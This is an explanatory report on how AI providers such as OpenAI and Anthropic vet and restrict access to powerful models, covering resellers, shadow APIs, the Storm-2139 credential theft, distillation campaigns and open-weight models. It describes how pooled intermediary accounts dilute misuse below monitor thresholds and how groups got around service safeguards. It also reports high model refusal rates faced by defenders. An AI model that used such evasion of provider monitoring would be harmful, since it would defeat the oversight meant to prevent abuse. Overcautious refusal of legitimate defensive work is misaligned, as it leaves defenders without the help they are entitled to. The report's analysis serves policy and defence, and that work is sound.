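An identity check confirms who applicants are, but the provider mostly has to take their word for what they intend. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that its measures can't prevent all misuse. A real company may also change its plans after approval, or hire someone who intends to use the model for something else.

Approved accounts also have to be kept from unapproved users. Security keys help prevent remote account theft, and OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1, 2026, to add one. Under separate rules, organisations may share access only with employees who need it and must report suspected misuse of their credentials immediately.

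Continued checking is harder when the provider keeps no record of requests. Some businesses pay for "zero data retention" because their data is confidential. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that these customers might face limits on the more permissive models, as might customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose. Customers approved for Daybreak have to arrange zero retention separately.

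Even with full records, the provider may not know who owns the system a customer is attacking. OpenAI lets customers test their own systems and, with permission, other people's. Trusted Access doesn't restrict which systems an agent's tools can reach. OpenAI instead tells customers to check each proposed action against the agreed scope and to stop the agent if that check isn't working. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the customer to enforce the most important limit.

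Through its partner programme, OpenAI leaves part of the checking to firms that know the client. A security firm such as CrowdStrike or NCC Group uses the model on a client's behalf, agrees the scope of testing with the client, and reviews the findings. The client never gets direct access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A security firm can check a client's contracts and visit its offices, which an API provider with thousands of customers could hardly do. The arrangement still depends on the firm being careful, and the client can keep whatever the firm gives it.

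### Hardly any figures

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people apply to these programmes, how many they turn down or later suspend, or how often those decisions are wrong. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding Trusted Access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, and the size of Project Glasswing is public. These admission numbers don't show whether the companies chose well.

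The most important figure would be how often approved customers misuse their access, though a low rate could mean either that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses misuse. How often companies mistakenly reject applications also matters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, but this referred to models refusing requests, not companies rejecting applications. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it was looking into sharing statistics on safety incidents that year.

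### Who should decide

A company that approves its own customers decides who may use a powerful technology. In *Structured access*, Shevlane considered the objection that this centralises power in developers, who may choose badly, have a commercial interest in selling access and are accountable to nobody.

Shevlane's first reply was that governments or independent bodies could set standards for which AI functions developers may offer to whom, much as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children. This answers the objection only where such rules exist. In OpenAI's programme, the company still decides who gets access, and neither a contract nor a purchase entitles a customer to it.

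The other reply was that giving everyone the technology doesn't give everyone power over it. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they get no say in how others use it. The weak also don't necessarily gain the most. If handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit, because the law lets them make arrests. Similarly, a boss may well be able to put an employee under AI surveillance, but the employee can't do the same to the boss.

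This argument is good for surveillance but weaker for cybersecurity. A small clinic has as much right as a bank to look for holes in its own network, and probably has fewer staff to do it. OpenAI made a similar point in April, saying it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In a policy paper that month, it argued against restricting such models to a very small number of partners, because attackers would not wait. Project Glasswing, a programme that restricted access in this way, began at about the same time with some 50 partners.

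By November OpenAI's rules had become harder on small defenders. Individuals can't apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception, and OpenAI reduces refusals on several of its newest models only for Red customers. A self-employed security researcher can therefore get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals to Blue customers for one of these models, Astra. The current rules favour large organisations, though there may be good safety reasons to wait, since the newer models can do more damage. OpenAI has promised objective criteria, but this is hard to check without figures on whom it turns away.

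### What outside researchers lose

People who study AI models often need more access than ordinary customers do. Bucknall and Trager examined which kinds of access published safety research had relied on, and asked AI researchers in interviews which kinds they considered most important. They found that insufficient access often limited research, though needs varied greatly between fields. Testing a model for political bias may require only its answers, while studying how it arrives at them requires measuring its internal activity.

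Bucknall and Trager proposed research APIs, which would give outside researchers only the access their work requires. These APIs might have to restore functions that providers have withdrawn from other customers, such as the log probabilities that Google no longer returns for its newer models. Approval makes that less risky, because only a few hundred people, all identified by the provider, would have access. Shevlane described another way to protect the weights, in which a researcher sends the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer runs it and returns the results. That should work well for a planned measurement, but less well for exploratory research, where researchers use each result to choose the next question.

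Researchers would still need the developer's permission to use the model. By September 2020, OpenAI's academic access programme for GPT-3 had tens of thousands of applicants but was starting with very few researchers. OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation. These are worthwhile subjects, but the company was choosing which research on its own model to favour.

OpenAI's current policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around its safeguards. An academic who wants to try to break the limits on GPT-6.2 Sol therefore needs OpenAI's permission, and a developer has a reason to prefer testers who won't embarrass it. Shevlane suggested a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who can use which functions. That organisation could give access to a critic whom the developer would rather keep out.

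## Resold access, training on outputs and open models

Approving a customer helps only if that customer is the one using the model, and some customers resell their access. People can also avoid the provider's checks by training their own model on the API's answers or by downloading a model that someone else has released.

### How an intermediary hides its users

An intermediary is a service, such as a model router or AI gateway, that passes other people's requests to a provider's model. Many do this openly. OpenRouter offers more than 300 models through one interface and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, according to 字母榜's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). Developers can use it to compare models without opening an account with every provider.

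A customer sends the intermediary a request with a credential that the intermediary issued. The intermediary replaces it with a credential from the provider, forwards the request, deducts the price from the customer's balance and returns the answer. The provider's account check works as intended, but it identifies the intermediary's account. 字母榜 points out that if someone abuses the model, the provider sees a single caller and can act only against the whole key, which also cuts off everyone else who uses it.

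An intermediary with many provider accounts can also mix its customers' requests together. Suppose it has 10,000 customers who each send 20 requests a day, and it spreads these at random over 100 accounts. Each account then carries 2,000 requests a day. If another customer sends 200 harmful requests in a day, each account gets about two of them. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests will raise about ten false flags per account, so two more would hardly stand out. If that customer had a separate account, 200 flagged requests would be unmistakable.

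Safety identifiers would separate the customers again, provided the intermediary sent honest ones.

### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

Some resellers use accounts that belong to other people. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it later named Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. By Microsoft's account, the group collected credentials that customers had left exposed online and used them to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The group altered what the service would do and sold access to others, with instructions for producing harmful content. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

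The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft also cut off the group's access and strengthened its own safeguards. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of the group's tools. It had identified two more members in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

Vetting customers more carefully would not have prevented this, because the group stole credentials from genuine customers. A list of permitted network addresses, like the one OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, would probably have made most of the stolen credentials useless.

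People still resell access to AI models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

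### An audit of shadow APIs

Shadow APIs are unofficial intermediaries that sell access to a model without documenting where that access comes from. Their customers are often people who can't afford the official service, don't have a payment method it accepts, or live where the provider doesn't sell it. 字母榜 describes pools of stolen accounts, leaked accounts and discounted subscriptions that let some sellers undercut the official price. A commentator estimates that these sellers charge 5% to 30% of it.

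*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of these services. Most of the team work at CISPA, a German information security research centre. They started with 92 projects, presented at two conferences in 2024, whose published code called a language model through an API, and found shadow APIs in 21. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of those APIs, collected any new addresses, and repeated the search until they found no more.

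The search found 17 services, used in 187 academic papers, of which 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. The papers are not a random sample, so they don't show how common shadow APIs are in research generally, but 21 of the 92 projects that the search began with (23%) used them.

Most of the researchers behind these papers worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself. The result is still discouraging for a provider, because the researchers left evidence of their use in public code under their own names, so they can't have worried much about the provider's terms.

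Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Eleven services used the same open-source gateway software or software derived from it, which suggests that a new service is easy to set up. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

### Which models the services delivered

The researchers tested three of the services closely between September and December 2025. They chose these three, labelled A, E and H, for their popularity, public access and range of models. Each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints.

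The researchers identified models with a fingerprinting program. It sends an endpoint a set of carefully chosen questions, turns the answers into a point in a mathematical space, and finds the nearest point in a database of known models. An endpoint failed if the nearest model wasn't the one advertised.

| Model on sale | Nearest match at A | Nearest match at E | Nearest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
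| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Same model | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same model |
| GPT-5 mini | Same model | Same model | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same model | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same model | DeepSeek-Chat |

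Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three matched the right model but at a suspiciously large distance. Zhang and colleagues also tried the program on endpoints they had built themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. It wrongly failed endpoints that ran the model they were supposed to 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain eleven.

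Of the eleven failures, four matched a small open-weight model from an unrelated family, which looks like a cheap model sold under the name of an expensive one. Two matched a DeepSeek model that answers without the step-by-step reasoning the customer had paid for. Another four matched a larger or newer model from the right family, which is harder to explain as an attempt to cheat customers.

The GPT-5 results at A and E are also puzzling. The program matched both endpoints to GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which is hard to believe of such a small model. Perhaps the services ran a stronger model that the program mistook for GLM-4, or sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B.

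A correct fingerprint did not guarantee quality either. All three services seemed to deliver the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 83.8% through Google's own API to about 37% through theirs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The services' prices did not predict the loss of accuracy.

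The researchers caution that a mismatch doesn't prove the operator meant to deceive, and that a fingerprint can't identify the hidden model with certainty. An endpoint that passes might still switch models the next day. The results cover three services over a few months, and the researchers don't extend them to the other 14.

More than half of the endpoints in the audit matched the model they advertised, so people in places where the provider refuses to sell could apparently still use it. But a criminal who buys GPT-5 for a difficult job and receives a weaker model has not got around OpenAI's limits.

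Buyers also risk being attacked by the intermediaries. 字母榜 cites *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study of 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries. Nine of them inserted malicious code into answers, 17 tried to use Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. A determined group can guard against this by checking everything it receives, but a student with a coding agent probably won't.

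Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could also reduce demand for resold access through academic pricing, sponsored research access and joint projects in which co-authors in supported countries run the official queries. These measures would draw honest researchers away from resellers, so a larger share of the remaining buyers would have a reason to conceal what they were doing.

### Approval for routers and gateways

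OpenAI responded to resale by extending its approval system to intermediaries. It announced the change in *Broad access through consistent standards*, published on its *Safety* news page on October 21, 2026. Since November 20, anyone whose service gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's review and approval first.

An app doesn't need OpenAI's approval just to use a model for its own features, so the airline can keep its baggage assistant as long as it follows the rest of OpenAI's policies. The distinction between using a model in a feature and reselling access to it is clear for the airline and OpenRouter, but less clear for a product that is little more than a chat window. Chipotle's support chatbot was an ordinary app feature, but for a while people could use it as a general coding model.

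Approved partners do some of the work of enforcing OpenAI's rules. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), they must have safeguards as strong as OpenAI requires, investigate possible violations, deal with any problems and coordinate enforcement between services. 字母榜 takes the last duty to mean that a user banned from one approved service should not be able to continue at another. To enforce such a ban, the services need a shared way to recognise that user.

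This is a problem for services that sell anonymity. 字母榜 gives the example of b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. It lets people log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, and had more than two million users by July. 字母榜 expects b.ai to change its product drastically or give up OpenAI's models.

The outlet 字母榜 guesses that OpenAI didn't ban resale because it found the intermediaries useful. They reach customers OpenAI can't easily serve, and those customers could switch to a rival's model on the same site within minutes. Approved partners could also watch for distillation on OpenAI's behalf. The outlet adds that approval may protect large routers from new competitors, since small ones will find the duties harder to afford. None of this comes from OpenAI, which says it wants consistent safeguards wherever people reach its models.

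The rule should work best on companies that want a lasting business. The operator of a shadow API that already hides its source has no reason to apply for approval. But the rule makes such a service easier to shut down, because OpenAI no longer has to show that anyone misused a model, only that the service resold access without approval, though it still has to find the accounts. The rule had been in force for about two weeks by early December, too short a time to judge its effect.

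### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic restricts customers by location and ownership. It doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia, but companies from those countries had continued to get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

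In 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from unsupported regions from using its services, wherever those companies operate. The ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that laws in those regions can force firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence agencies. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to advance their own models through distillation.

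A new version of Anthropic's rule took effect on November 12, 2026. It covers any entity headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, and any entity controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification, but Russian media presented it as a new ban on employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule dated from the year before.

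The words about control matter because ownership can run through several companies. Suppose a firm in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The Beijing firm's share of the software firm is then only 36% (60% of 60%), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A rule that only multiplied shares would allow the software firm access.

Anthropic has to learn this from company registers and from what customers tell it. A businessman in Singapore could own 100% of a company on paper while taking instructions from Beijing. The rule therefore works best against large companies whose ownership is public, which also have the most to gain from copying a model. It does little to stop an individual who buys access from a shadow API.

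People may have to prove their identity after using Claude from an unsupported region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found conflicting reports the day after the new version took effect. Some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. These anecdotes don't establish how many people, if any, Anthropic wrongly excluded. But the rule is based on where people are and who owns their company, whereas a passport shows nationality.

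### Training a model on another model's answers

In distillation, someone sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains another model on the pairs. The simplest version is ordinary fine-tuning. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the *i*-th prompt and *y<sub>i,t</sub>* the *t*-th token of the strong model's answer to it. For *N* pairs, the training reduces

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log_2 q_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

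Here *q<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the new model, with parameters *θ*, gives to the token the strong model wrote. If that probability is one in eight, the token adds 3 bits to the sum, because 2³ = 8. If training raises it to one half, the token adds only 1 bit. The new model gradually learns to write what the strong model would have written.

When an API also returns log probabilities, the copier can see which other tokens the strong model could have produced and how likely each was. The new model then learns more from the same number of requests.

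The main problem for a provider that wants to limit use is that a model trained on its model's outputs can gain the abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI gives this as its reason for restricting training on its outputs.

How much ability carries over is disputed. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the copies picked up its confident style but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy. Later results with models that reason at length were stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples produced with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the same Qwen model trained by trial and error without R1's answers.

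DeepSeek owned both the data and the R1 model, so it could train on R1's full written reasoning. Someone copying a closed model usually gets only the answers and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
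|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

That is an average of about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily get through in a few weeks. A limit on each account wouldn't have stopped the campaigns unless it was low enough to annoy ordinary customers. The price wouldn't have stopped them either. At $40 per million output tokens, the current rate for Claude Fable 5.2, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $640,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models.

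Anthropic said the companies had reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them based on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with all three. Critics added that AI developers, including Anthropic, had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

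The figures don't show how much the copied answers improved each company's model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth of the number of samples in its own R1 experiment. That could help with a narrow skill but is unlikely to account for a whole model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have helped much more.

### Defences against copying

OpenAI began hiding its models' raw reasoning in September 2024, with o1, and shows users a summary instead. It cited competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic's ban on edits around its newest models' hidden reasoning is also meant to prevent copying.

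Hiding a model's reasoning removes some of the best training material, as DeepSeek's experiment suggests, but it leaves the answers, which honest customers pay for. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain how it might have arrived at a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such an explanation may be good enough to train on even if it differs from what the model did.

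Detecting groups of related accounts is probably more useful than judging single requests, since a request for help with code looks the same whether or not the answer will be used to train another model. Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike, share payment methods or send similar requests at similar times. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. But the campaign had already produced millions of exchanges, and when Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

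Contracts are the other defence. OpenAI's policy of November 2026 forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train a substitute for those models. Customers also may not have a model write training tasks, score a rival's answers or choose which data to keep, even if someone else does the training. They may still use OpenAI's models for research, evaluation and software development.

The same requests can serve both a permitted and a prohibited use. The policy allows a company to have GPT-6 Sol score two chatbots' answers to help it choose which to buy. If the company later uses those scores to train a rival chatbot, it breaks the policy.

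Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published data on how much any of these defences reduces distillation. The effect would be hard to measure, because providers don't notice the most successful campaigns.

### When an open-weight model is good enough

People can use an open-weight model without having to get around a closed model's interface limits, so those limits matter only for tasks that the available open-weight models can't do well enough.

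Let *V<sub>c</sub>* be what a forbidden task is worth to someone who does it with the closed model, *V<sub>o</sub>* what it is worth with the best open-weight model, and *C* the cost of getting around the closed model's limits. Ignoring the cost of running either model, it makes sense to evade the limits only if

$$V_c - V_o > C$$

Suppose a fraud would earn $50,000 with the closed model and $10,000 with the open one, and evading the provider's limits costs $30,000. The criminal would earn $40,000 more with the closed model, which exceeds the cost of evasion. If a better open model raises the $10,000 to $25,000, the gain from using the closed model falls to $25,000 and evasion is no longer worth the cost. The provider would see fewer attacks and might conclude that its limits had improved, even though the criminal would be earning $25,000 with a model that nobody can switch off.

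How long a limit matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. In October 2025 it estimated about three months on average, using a newer index that combines many benchmarks. Because the two estimates use different methods, the lag may have shrunk by less than the difference between them. As of December 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and are still some months behind the leading closed models.

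The average lag of open-weight models can be misleading about a particular danger. They might be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in finding software flaws, or the other way round. The estimates also compare only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. Very large open-weight models need expensive computers, but people can rent those or pay a company that hosts the model.

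If the makers of open-weight models train on closed models' answers, this distillation may shorten the time they take to catch up. Defences against copying would then keep every other limit useful for longer, though nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

A few months matter most when defenders can do something with them. Suppose a new closed model can find a large number of flaws in widely used software, and only defenders have access to it. If they fix a steady share of the remaining flaws each month, the following share will be left when an open-weight model catches up:

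| Share fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month lag lets them fix about half, and a year lets them fix nearly all. A provider can therefore gain as much by helping defenders work faster as by holding attackers back longer. This is a reason for programmes such as Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. If the provider shut defenders out too, all the flaws would still be there when the open model arrived.

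Three months helps very little when protection takes years to build, as with developing new vaccines or replacing old industrial equipment. It also helps little against uses with no obvious countermeasure, such as writing propaganda, which open-weight models can already do well.

If open models keep matching each new closed model within a few months, interface limits will only cover the newest abilities, and defenders will have to finish each round of repairs before the next model comes out.
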